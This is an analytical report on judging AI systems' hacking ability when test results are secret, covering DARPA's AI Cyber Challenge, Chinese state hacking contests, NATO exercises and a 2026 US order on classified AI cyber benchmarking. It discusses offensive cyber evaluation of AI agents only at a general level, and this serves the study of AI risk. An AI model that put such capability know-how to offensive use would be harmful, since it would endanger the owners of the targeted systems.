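# Judging AI hacking ability when test results are classified or unpublished

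## What is being measured, and in what ways are results withheld?

AI systems can do part of the work of breaking into computers. Companies, universities, government institutes and armed forces test how much of this work AI can do, but they differ widely in how much they publish. Some publish nearly everything. Militaries, intelligence agencies and the organisers of state-backed contests often publish little or nothing, though they have the motive and the money to run unusually realistic tests. Outsiders who want to judge how well AI can hack therefore have an incomplete record, and need to know what is missing from it.

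The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is near the open end of the range. Teams' programs searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. DARPA (2025) released the procedures and scoring guide in March 2025, and the final was held that August. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the programs in the final found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at about $152 per task. DARPA says the code of all seven finalists is now open source.

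China's first Robot Hacking Games, in 2017, tested much the same skills. Cary (2021), in *Robot Hacking Games*, names the winner, a military academy, and the government bodies that supervised the event, but gives no scores or list of targets. Schneier (2022), in an essay also titled *Robot Hacking Games*, says that details of these events are few and exist only in Chinese. Outsiders can work out what the American machines did, how often and at what price, but they know little more about the Chinese winner's performance than that it beat 21 other teams.

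### From a flaw to a break-in

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a chain of stages that starts with reconnaissance, when attackers choose a target and gather information about it. They then look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Next they need an exploit, a working method or program that turns the vulnerability into unauthorised access or control. The exploit typically gets them into one machine. They may then have to move through the network to the machines that hold what they want, and keep their access long enough to steal the data or wreck the systems.

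A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, instead applies the term to an attack that exploits such a flaw. One announcement of "a zero-day" may therefore refer to a flaw and another to an attack.

The difference between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it matters when reading results. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team in DARPA's contest proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing, and did not have to take control of it. A July 2026 test shows how wide the gap can be. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it well below the newest leading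 models at developing exploits (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on the exploit benchmark but never reached its top level, full control of the target, which the leading American models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks.

Testers mostly use stand-ins for real victims. One is the capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which entrants score by breaking into prepared targets and retrieving hidden strings called "flags". Another is the cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. A range can test a whole chain of steps, while most other tests measure a single skill. Ranges are still simplified, and those that UK AISI uses have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert.

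Evaluators seldom test a language model alone. A model by itself produces text, and software called a scaffold gives it tools, memory and instructions. Together they can act as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds vulnerabilities and then patches or exploits them without human help. The systems in DARPA's 2016 contest used no language models, but later contestants built theirs around them.

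Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, and it can change a score greatly. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, collect examples from 2024. Models had solved 5 percent of one type of task on a published test before a Google team changed the agent software and got 100 percent. On another test, five weeks of work raised GPT-4o's score from 40 percent to 92 percent. One of Petrov and Volkov's own agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition in March 2025, but only 5 of 62 in another a week later. They had not designed the agent's software to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the second set required. A low score may therefore reflect the testers' preparation more than the model's ability.

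### Five facts behind a result

To interpret any result, a reader needs to know what the targets were, what access the system had at the start, what help it got from people and tools, how much time and computing power it could use, and how many attempts it made.

The term "hacking" covers very different targets. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent of a high-school-level capture-the-flag (CTF) competition but solved nothing in a professional one. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports tests on three practice machines that all have public walkthroughs. The models may have read these walkthroughs in training, so solving a machine does not by itself prove that the agent reasoned its way in.

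A success rate also depends on the number of targets. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that the AI systems in DARPA's contest found 77 percent of the planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the rate for the same 54 finds to 86 percent. Bengio and colleagues still give 77 percent and credit it to one AI system, although DARPA counted the finds of all seven together. Their summary also places that system in the top 5 percent of more than 400 mostly human teams, a ranking that fits a different event, Petrov and Volkov's contest with 403 registered teams. Readers can catch these errors because both organisers published their counts.

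It is easy to overlook how much access an AI has at the start of a test. The agents in *Big Enough to Break Out* received the name, operating system and network address of the machine, but no plan of attack. In UK AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. In some tests the AI is given the program's source code, and Bengio and colleagues warn that those results do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

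An AI system being tested can get help from people, from software or from having a restraint removed. DARPA barred human intervention in its final, whereas some of the Chinese contests have allowed mixed teams of people and machines. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is a sensible way to test capability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on.

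Reports need to state the budget because a system may fail only by running out of time. Zhang and colleagues give DARPA's terms in full: around 143 hours of running time, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for each team. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several national AI institutes, the testers capped each run at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), also tried a cap of 5 million, and checked how often runs failed because of the cap. They ran each task ten times.

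Repeated attempts of that kind are needed to interpret a success. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's heading for the same test described the model as getting halfway. Both can be right, because a model that finishes once in ten attempts may typically stall in the middle. If the testers had released only the best run, outsiders could not have known whether the model usually finished or usually stalled. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for authorised break-in testing, argues that a paper reporting only its successes "miscalibrates its readers".

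The thresholds at which AI companies consider a model dangerous depend on the same facts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists such thresholds. One route to OpenAI's "High" level is automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", while its "Critical" level refers to hardened real-world systems and no human intervention. The AI company Magic's threshold includes a budget of three months and $1 million of computing. Readers can't tell whether a model has met any of these thresholds from a report that says only that it succeeded.

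### "It broke in"

If an army's research office announced that its AI agent had broken into a company's network, most people would picture a real firm with a security team on duty.

The target was an undefended practice network of six machines running old software with well-documented flaws. The agent started with a working employee password, so it didn't have to break in from outside. An operator stepped in twice to steer it out of a dead end. Each attempt could take ten hours and cost $2,000, and the agent succeeded once in 25 attempts. With these details added, the announcement is still true, but it describes a system that needs human help and about $50,000 per success against an easy target.

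"It broke in" would also be true of an alarming system, one that could break into an up-to-date network with live defenders nine times in ten, without a password or an operator, in forty minutes and for $30 per attempt.

Even the first version's success rate of 4 percent per try gives a persistent attacker a good chance of getting in. An attacker who can try 50 times unnoticed, with each try independent of the others, has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.96^50) of succeeding at least once, at a cost of at most $100,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failed tries, which a range without defenders or alert penalties cannot measure.

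### Four ways to withhold a result

A classified result is one that cannot legally be released to people without clearance. Outsiders may still learn that a programme exists, who runs it, or which company won a contract, but sometimes they learn none of this. When Cary added up American work on automated hacking tools, he could list three DARPA programmes but also had to allow for "any classified programs", and he could not say how large those were.

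An unpublished result is one that its holder could release but has not. The holder can publish flattering results and withhold the rest. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools to their contest, expecting them to welcome the publicity. None accepted, though one other start-up volunteered. They guess that such firms either serve particular customers, and so don't need to prove themselves in public, or have other ways of showing their worth. Outsiders know that the products exist and perhaps that someone pays for them, which is weak evidence that they work and doesn't show how well.

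Some results are withheld only until the flaws are fixed. DARPA's contestants found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones, and DARPA announced the number while the details went privately to the software's maintainers. This is the mildest form of secrecy, because outsiders get the count at once and can check it later if the details are eventually published. Delays can last longer than promised. In August 2025 DARPA promised the contest's challenges and telemetry (the machine records of the event) "in the coming weeks", but in February 2026 Zhang and colleagues described the competition database and complete challenge code as still awaiting public release.

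Finally, a tester can publish a score and keep the tasks private. If two models are given the same hidden test under the same conditions, readers can still learn which did better and by how much, and can follow the scores from year to year. But they cannot judge how hard the tasks were, whether the tasks resemble real targets, or whether the marking was sound. A hidden test therefore gives much stronger evidence that a model is an improvement on last year's than that it can break into a bank.

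One event can involve several of these. DARPA's made its scores public but delayed disclosing the real flaws, with a further delay on releasing the data.

### Why testers keep results back

The plainest reason to withhold results is that they reveal unpatched flaws. Publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed makes it available to criminals. At Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, the organisers pass the findings to the product's makers so that they can fix them (Insurance Journal, 2025). A 2018 regulation requires entrants in Chinese contests to tell the government first, and Cary, quoted in the same article, says that in practice the flaws went to the state for use in operations. The public sees no technical details in either case, but the secrecy at Pwn2Own lasts only until the repair, while in the Chinese contests it may serve to delay the repair.

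States also have their own abilities and targets to protect. A zero-day keeps its full value only while the maintainers are unaware of it, so a government that announces that it has broken a product gives the maker a reason to look for the flaw. The announcement also reveals to rivals which products the government has been studying. Even a bare success rate would help an adversary decide how much to spend on defence. States have reason to hide weak results too, since these would show an adversary where it can be less vigilant.

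The last reason for withholding test material is to keep the test valid. Models learn from text on the internet, so a test whose questions and answers are online may end up in the training data. Scores then rise without any gain in ability, a problem known as data contamination. DARPA's organisers guarded against this by making most of their planted flaws by hand, as new flaws modelled on old ones. Keeping a test private preserves its usefulness but prevents outsiders from inspecting it. Publication allows that inspection, but once the 63 planted flaws are fully public, they are no longer a clean test for any model trained afterwards.

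## What do military and state hacking contests disclose?

Outsiders know that China's hacking contests exist and often who runs them, but they seldom learn how well anyone did. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the contests are unmatched in number and scale. It identified 129 different competitions since 2004 and found that China hosted between 45 and 56 in each of the last three years it covered. The backers include the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service) and the armed forces. Many of the contests are large and public. The police ministry's Wangding Cup, for example, drew more than 35,000 people in one year.

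### The Robot Hacking Games

The Robot Hacking Games are the most directly relevant to automated hacking, because the entrants were machines. Most of what English-language readers know about them comes from Cary's 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

Chinese policymakers had followed DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the 2016 contest between fully automatic systems, since its announcement in 2014. The first Robot Hacking Games, held in Wuhan in late 2017, closely imitated the DARPA contest, including the coloured lights on the server racks. The machines again had to find, patch and exploit vulnerabilities, but the scoring was different. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Ukraine and Russia. The National University of Defense Technology, an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), won.

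Three civilian bodies supervised the event: the Central Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Education and the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Cary calls the bureau's motive unclear. It secures government networks, but some of its regional offices also help run hacking operations, and either role would explain its interest.

The armed forces became more involved from 2019. That year the PLA Information Engineering University, which belongs to the part of the military responsible for hacking operations, and the Cyberspace Administration oversaw the third Qiangwang Cup, a contest for college students. In 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development, managed the Zongheng Cup. This contest added a three-on-three capture-the-flag match in which each team had two people and an automated system. Even if a score from such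 a match were public, outsiders could not tell how much of it was due to the automated system.

Cary had to work out who ran the Zongheng Cup. He writes in an endnote that the laboratory "is not well publicized". He traced it through the affiliations that three researchers gave in a 2015 paper, and then a media report that placed their institute under a PLA department the military has since reorganised. He concludes that the institute "should" now belong to the Equipment Development Department. The inference is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the main text would take it for an established fact.

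Outsiders learned the formats, the supervising bodies and some of the winners from the study. They also learned that China had held at least seven such competitions since 2017, or at least a dozen counting preliminary rounds, and that one company, IntegrityTech, had hosted all of them and owned the format. Besides the scores and targets, Cary does not report how many flaws the machines found, how long they had, or whether the organisers kept copies of the entrants' tools. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know the targets, starting access, help, budget and number of attempts, and his account gives only a rough idea of the help.

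The scores and targets may be missing because of a lack of sources rather than secrecy. Cary's endnotes refer mostly to public Chinese web pages, many of them written by participants. The National University of Defense Technology announced the 2017 victory of its team, Halfbit, on its own website. Zhejiang University reported that its team had taken a third prize. The security company Qi An Xin announced in March 2021 that a team called IQ had won that year's games. These organizations were not hiding the event, and scores may well have appeared in Chinese coverage that nobody has translated. Cary was also writing a policy paper about who ran the games and why, so he had little reason to reconstruct the scoreboard.

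Outsiders can't tell from the organisers' silence whether they kept the tools. A military laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet if it had copied the winning system, and no reason to issue a denial if it had copied nothing.

Routine contests can also leave such gaps. *第十届工业信息安全技能大赛工控安全锦标赛收官* (Zhu, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers a 2026 state-run competition in attacking and defending industrial control systems and connected cars. The competition drew 136 teams and more than 400 contestants. The report gives the number of first, second and third prizes, but no winners' names or scores. The organisers may have published them elsewhere, or may have thought readers wouldn't care.

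### The 2018 reporting rule and the Tianfu Cup

The evidence of deliberate secrecy is much better for the Tianfu Cup, where human researchers break into commercial products using flaws they found themselves. It began as a replacement for Pwn2Own, a foreign contest. Chinese companies won Pwn2Own's overall title every time from its introduction in 2016 until they stopped attending, according to Dustin Childs, one of its organisers, quoted in Insurance Journal. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained publicly that flaws discovered by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in 2018, and China started the Tianfu Cup that year.

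The rule that contest entrants must report flaws to the government first also dates from 2018. Under a law that took effect in 2021, flaws that Chinese researchers find in their ordinary work, as well as in contests, must be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The law also restricts companies from sharing the information before the government has had a chance to act. China's foreign ministry disputes that the rules have a sinister purpose. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that they aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support telling a product's makers about flaws, including foreign makers.

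Both descriptions could be accurate. Even if a researcher told the maker and the ministry on the same day, the ministry would know of the flaw while it was being repaired, which often takes well over 48 hours. The wording of the rules doesn't establish how the state uses that time.

Some evidence about this came from Apple, which said in 2019 that it had patched an iPhone flaw that attackers had exploited through websites with content related to the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. According to The Conversation, it later emerged that a contestant had won a prize for the same flaw at the Tianfu Cup, and the government allegedly acquired it and kept it from Apple. In chat records from a purported leak of files from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. They evidently believed that the ministry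 had them. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, judged the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. China rejects the related American charges against i-Soon employees.

This is fairly good evidence that flaws moved from a contest to the state, though it rests on a few cases and a leak that nobody has officially confirmed. Greg Austin, a consultant quoted in the same article, says American intelligence agencies also keep flaws to themselves so that they can attack foreign systems. Western experts say the difference is that China requires researchers to hand over the flaws they find, while the United States doesn't.

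The Tianfu Cup used to advertise its results. STAR Labs (2019), an entrant from Singapore, announced that its researcher had broken into Adobe's PDF reader there. *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that entrants earned $1.9 million in 2021 for attacks on Windows, Apple's iOS, the Chrome browser and other products. The contest did not take place in 2024 or 2025. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, now apparently under the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry named in the leaked chats, and little about it has become public.

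VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* is not a strong source, but it reports that the organisers quickly deleted a social media post about the event, that the official website blocked visitors from outside China and went offline afterwards, and that no results appeared. The targets included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11. The total prize money fell to one million yuan, about $140,000. Cary describes a government policy from September 2018 of lowering prizes whenever a state body is involved, so the drop need not mean a weaker contest.

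The 2018 rule, as reported, concerns flaws, so it can explain why outsiders get no technical details, but not why a contest would withhold a list of winners or the number of successful attacks. The Tianfu Cup published such information for years while the rule was in force and then stopped, which suggests that the organisers chose to stop. No comparable change is known for the Robot Hacking Games.

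### AI agents in a state-backed final

Cary notes that the systems in the early Robot Hacking Games used no machine learning and relied on reasoning procedures their programmers had written in advance. Even complete results from 2017 would therefore be almost no help in judging what a system built around a language model can do.

AI agents competed in Hong Kong in August 2026. Media OutReach Newswire's *Hong Kong hosts 40 teams for AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026), a press release from the organisers, describes a contest run by the city government's Digital Policy Office, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, an industry association and the telephone company China Mobile Hong Kong, with the police force's cybercrime bureau among the co-organisers. After a 12-hour online qualifying round, 40 teams of up to three people reached the final: 20 from mainland China, 18 from Hong Kong and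 two from elsewhere. AI was to carry out the attacks, and AI agents were to defend on their own. Prizes totalled HK$180,000 (about US$23,000).

A Chinese magazine's account of the final, 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), adds that 290 teams entered and that the contestants designed and deployed the agents themselves. Technical experts explained the contest platform's design to invited observers. The account includes no scores and does not name the AI models the teams used. Civilian and police bodies oversaw the contest, so it is evidence of official interest in AI hacking agents but not evidence about the PLA's own agents.

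### Locked Shields and Cyber Flag

Western military exercises are a useful comparison because their organisers seek publicity. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run Locked Shields every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) says that more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in 2026. Sixteen teams spent two days defending the systems of the fictional country of Berylia against about 8,000 attacks. The targets included power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system. The centre also names dozens of its industrial partners.

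This is far more than Cary could find about Wuhan, but very little of it concerns performance. On the opening day, the centre gave a figure of 8,000 attacks, so this is the number planned rather than a count of attacks carried out. Outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it because they have no figure for how many attacks succeeded.

The organisers did not disclose even the order of the top three teams. Kovacs (2026), in *Locked Shields 2026*, lists them "in no particular order": France with Sweden, Latvia with Singapore, and a joint team from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026), published by LMT, a Latvian company with nine employees in the exercise, says that the Latvian and Singaporean team came first. Nordic Defence Sector (2026) puts the Swedish and French team third. If both are right, the German-speaking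 countries and Luxembourg came second. The scores have not become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the winners were far ahead or whether all three teams did badly.

Even a full set of scores would not measure hacking ability. The teams in Locked Shields are defenders who also handle legal questions, public communications and government-level decisions. In 2025 the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). A high total may come from good legal work and teamwork, and totals from before and after the change are not comparable.

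AI played some part in both years, but the descriptions are vague. The centre listed "AI-driven narratives" among the new features of 2025, which sounds more like material for the storyline than hacking. In 2026 it described integrating AI "across key components of the exercise". The Estonian site AM.ee was more specific, reporting in *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026) that AI tools helped attackers find new weaknesses and helped defenders spot anomalies faster. It did not name the tools or say how many of the 8,000 attacks involved them.

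U.S. Cyber Command publishes less about its equivalent exercise, Cyber Flag. *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise* (2026) gives the dates (13 to 31 July), the number of people (more than 600, from over 20 nations) and the name of the simulated network they used, but no ranking, scores or list of targets. The nearest thing to a result is a Canadian general's remark that the event was a resounding success if measured by the "interest, energy and dedication" of those involved.

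Cyber Command does, however, disclose that the organisers expanded their use of AI in 2026 to imitate the exercise's fictional enemy. The officer in charge of the opposing side said this also helped them anticipate what real attackers might do. AI was therefore used on the attacking side, but "emulating" an enemy could mean anything from writing deceptive emails to running a whole intrusion, and Cyber Command does not say which.

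Details about performance sometimes come out by accident. At Cyber Coalition, another NATO exercise, about 1,800 people from 34 countries defended digital versions of their own national systems over seven days in late 2026. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes a map on which green dots marked teams whose virtual power grids were still running and red dots marked those whose grids the attackers had crippled. A member of the Irish military said that one of Ireland's two teams had gone red for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering, that the other had stayed green throughout, and that there was a lot of red elsewhere. This account reveals more about actual performance than Cyber Command published about the whole of Cyber Flag. It is still hard to use, because each country adapted the scenario to its own systems and some may have set themselves an easier test. The article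 also describes AI as "oddly peripheral to the action".

The allied exercises disclose little more about performance than the Robot Hacking Games did. Few people would conclude from this that NATO is hiding an extraordinary weapon, and the same caution should apply to the missing scores from Wuhan.

### From running a contest to having the capability

The Chinese military is clearly interested in automated hacking, since it put its weapons-development department in charge of a contest in it, but running such contests doesn't by itself show that the military is good at it. Recruitment is also a plausible motive. Cary suggests it for the Qiangwang Cup, where a military university with ties to hacking units could observe promising students.

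Access to the tools is also likely, though less certain. Cary argues that the PLA's role as organiser puts it in an ideal position to judge and attract the best of them, and he expects the state to do with these systems what it reportedly did with the iPhone flaw. Whoever receives a working attack on the current iPhone can use it that day, but a cyber reasoning system that did well on contest software may need a lot of work before it finds anything in real products. In the United States, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest got a contract to deploy its system on Defense Department networks. Yet five years later, Cary found that such tools were in use only piecemeal, mainly for finding flaws, and that building most exploits still took hands-on human work.

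Access does not establish a level of performance, because a contest has a winner however weak the field is. Attendance is a poor guide to the strength of the field in China, where party committees at universities and companies can press their organisations to take part. A person familiar with the Wuhan event told Cary that one Chinese team had copied code published by a participant in the American contest and hoped it would work.

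The Wuhan contest offers one point of comparison with American systems. Cary writes that the military academy beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, so its system was presumably at least as good, on that day and under those rules, as one of the seven best American systems of the year before. That would be more informative than any headcount, because outsiders know how the American finalists performed. But the link to DARPA's contest is uncertain. The American team in Wuhan was called Highlander, a name that no entrant in DARPA's contest had used, and Cary connects the two through the CV of a researcher at the University of California, Riverside. He says that no source directly confirms that this researcher led the team. Even if the researcher did, the comparison would only set a minimum for 2017 and for systems without machine learning.

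Weak armies have as much reason to hold contests as strong ones, and perhaps more. China adopted the format after an American contest impressed Chinese policymakers. DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge and moved the research into separate, less public programmes. Ranking the two countries by the number of contests they held between 2017 and 2021 would have put China far ahead, but would have measured only a difference in how the two governments prefer to sponsor research.

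The use of AI in a military hacking exercise doesn't necessarily mean that the AI did any hacking. Crossed Swords, a NATO exercise run by the Tallinn centre, covers offensive as well as defensive operations, and in 2025 it included an experiment that used AI only for planning. The exercise's two directors later described the experiment in a presentation, *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025). The organisers put freely available language models on a single server with limited computing power and loaded it with planning manuals and background on the scenario. Staff then drew up their plans, first without the models and then with them. The directors report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours, but that an expert still had to check the output for errors and gaps.

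*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Crossed Swords brought AI agents and OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into its offensive training. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that November. The phrase "AI in a NATO offensive exercise" fits both these working agents and the planning assistant used in 2025. Because the 2026 agents depended on OpenAI's help, published tests of OpenAI's models are a better guide to what the agents could do than the fact that NATO used them.

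## What has the US government disclosed of its secret AI tests?

The US government has disclosed how it organises its secret AI tests, but hardly anything about their results. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a classified process to measure how well commercial AI models can hack. The order is public, but the test material, the scores and the threshold at which officials become concerned are secret. Officials have also withheld a set of rules that one of them implied was unclassified. The most dramatic result made public so far came from a senator, who said at a banking hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

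### The order of 2 June 2026

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Benchmarking means running models through a standard set of tests to compare them. The departments had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models.

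The benchmarking is meant to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). The order does not define the term any other way, so outsiders cannot work out which models qualify. The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House, but does not need their agreement.

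It is not entirely clear what the director decides. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and someone else might judge each model against it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes the sentence to mean that the director designates the models. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, reads it as covering both decisions and points out that the same official would then set the threshold and apply it.

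The departments are to carry out this work while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This is the only provision in the order for anyone outside government to see a result. The order does not name the person who decides what is appropriate, and the "researchers" could be independent academics or only people who already hold a security clearance. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold will also be shared only "as appropriate", but the order applies that phrase to the assessments. A company might therefore learn how its model did without learning the threshold.

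Some results shared with developers could still become public, because AI companies usually publish a long document called a system card when they release a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable (a more limited version of Mythos) both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, a British government body. Neither card lists any from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Companies could not legally publish the NSA's findings in a system card while they remain classified.

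Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, and the public may have to wait much longer. News reports often describe this period, inaccurately, as a month of vetting before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would satisfy the order.

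The 30-day limit is one of the few hard facts available about the test conditions. When a model goes through the framework, government testers get it at most 30 days before anyone else outside the company, although nothing prevents them from testing it further afterwards. The AI company Magic allows for three months of work in its definition of a dangerous cyber capability. A test that had to finish within 30 days could not run an attack of that length in real time.

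Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. But the government soon turned to export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit group filed in a lawsuit over the framework. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing would presumably have considered this.

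The order does not require any agency to publish anything about the tests, even the number of models tested or the number that reached the threshold.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had been the main American body that both tested models before release and told the public about them. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that, in the week after the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The article is available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction.

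The same people said that CAISI was still testing models internally. Its findings from this period are therefore mostly unpublished rather than classified. A new director or a vote in Congress could quickly reverse a civilian agency's decision not to publish a report.

The centre had come under pressure before June. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The Journal's sources say White House officials ordered its removal.

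The halt was not complete. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also appeared that summer. The government went on publishing about foreign models while it withheld assessments of the American models it was testing before release. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, which companies hand over early and in confidence. They may also have seen little point in withholding the Kimi K3 report, since UK AISI could have published it alone. The report's unflattering finding on Kimi K3 also suited Washington. The report did include some results for American models, which the two institutes ran for comparison.

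In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The AP story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials as saying the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's description fits November better than July, when the Kimi K3 assessment was published.

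In June, the explanation was that publication would halt while the order was being implemented. Officials say they met the order's 60-day deadline, which passed on 1 August, so this no longer explains the silence well. A staff shortage might explain part of it. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and staff have been leaving. But that does not explain why publication stopped in June, when the Journal's sources described a direct instruction.

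Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control directive took it offline, and that this unpublished evaluation had little influence on the outcome. Outsiders cannot judge whether the directive was a reasonable response to the model's abilities, because they have seen neither the test nor the government's reasoning.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

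The White House finished the framework on time but declined to publish it. On 3 August an unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials also would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Some of the framework's content has leaked. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft. According to that report, they asked the government not to interfere when developers compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says the three companies and Meta were still waiting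 to see details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. Other press reports say that it covers only the most advanced proprietary models from American developers and leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The NSA may still test open models, since the benchmarking clause in the order refers to AI models in general.

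Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. When no records had arrived by 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Only the cyber director's office had addressed the substance of the request, saying it would need more than 20 days to respond because of limited resources. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed the same day, argues that the order makes only the benchmarking classified, so the public should be able to request the framework.

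The group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It also wants the same kinds of information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July where government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. It expressly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold, so even a complete victory would not produce any test scores. But it could show how the government gets access to models and under what conditions, which readers would need to know to interpret any scores released later.

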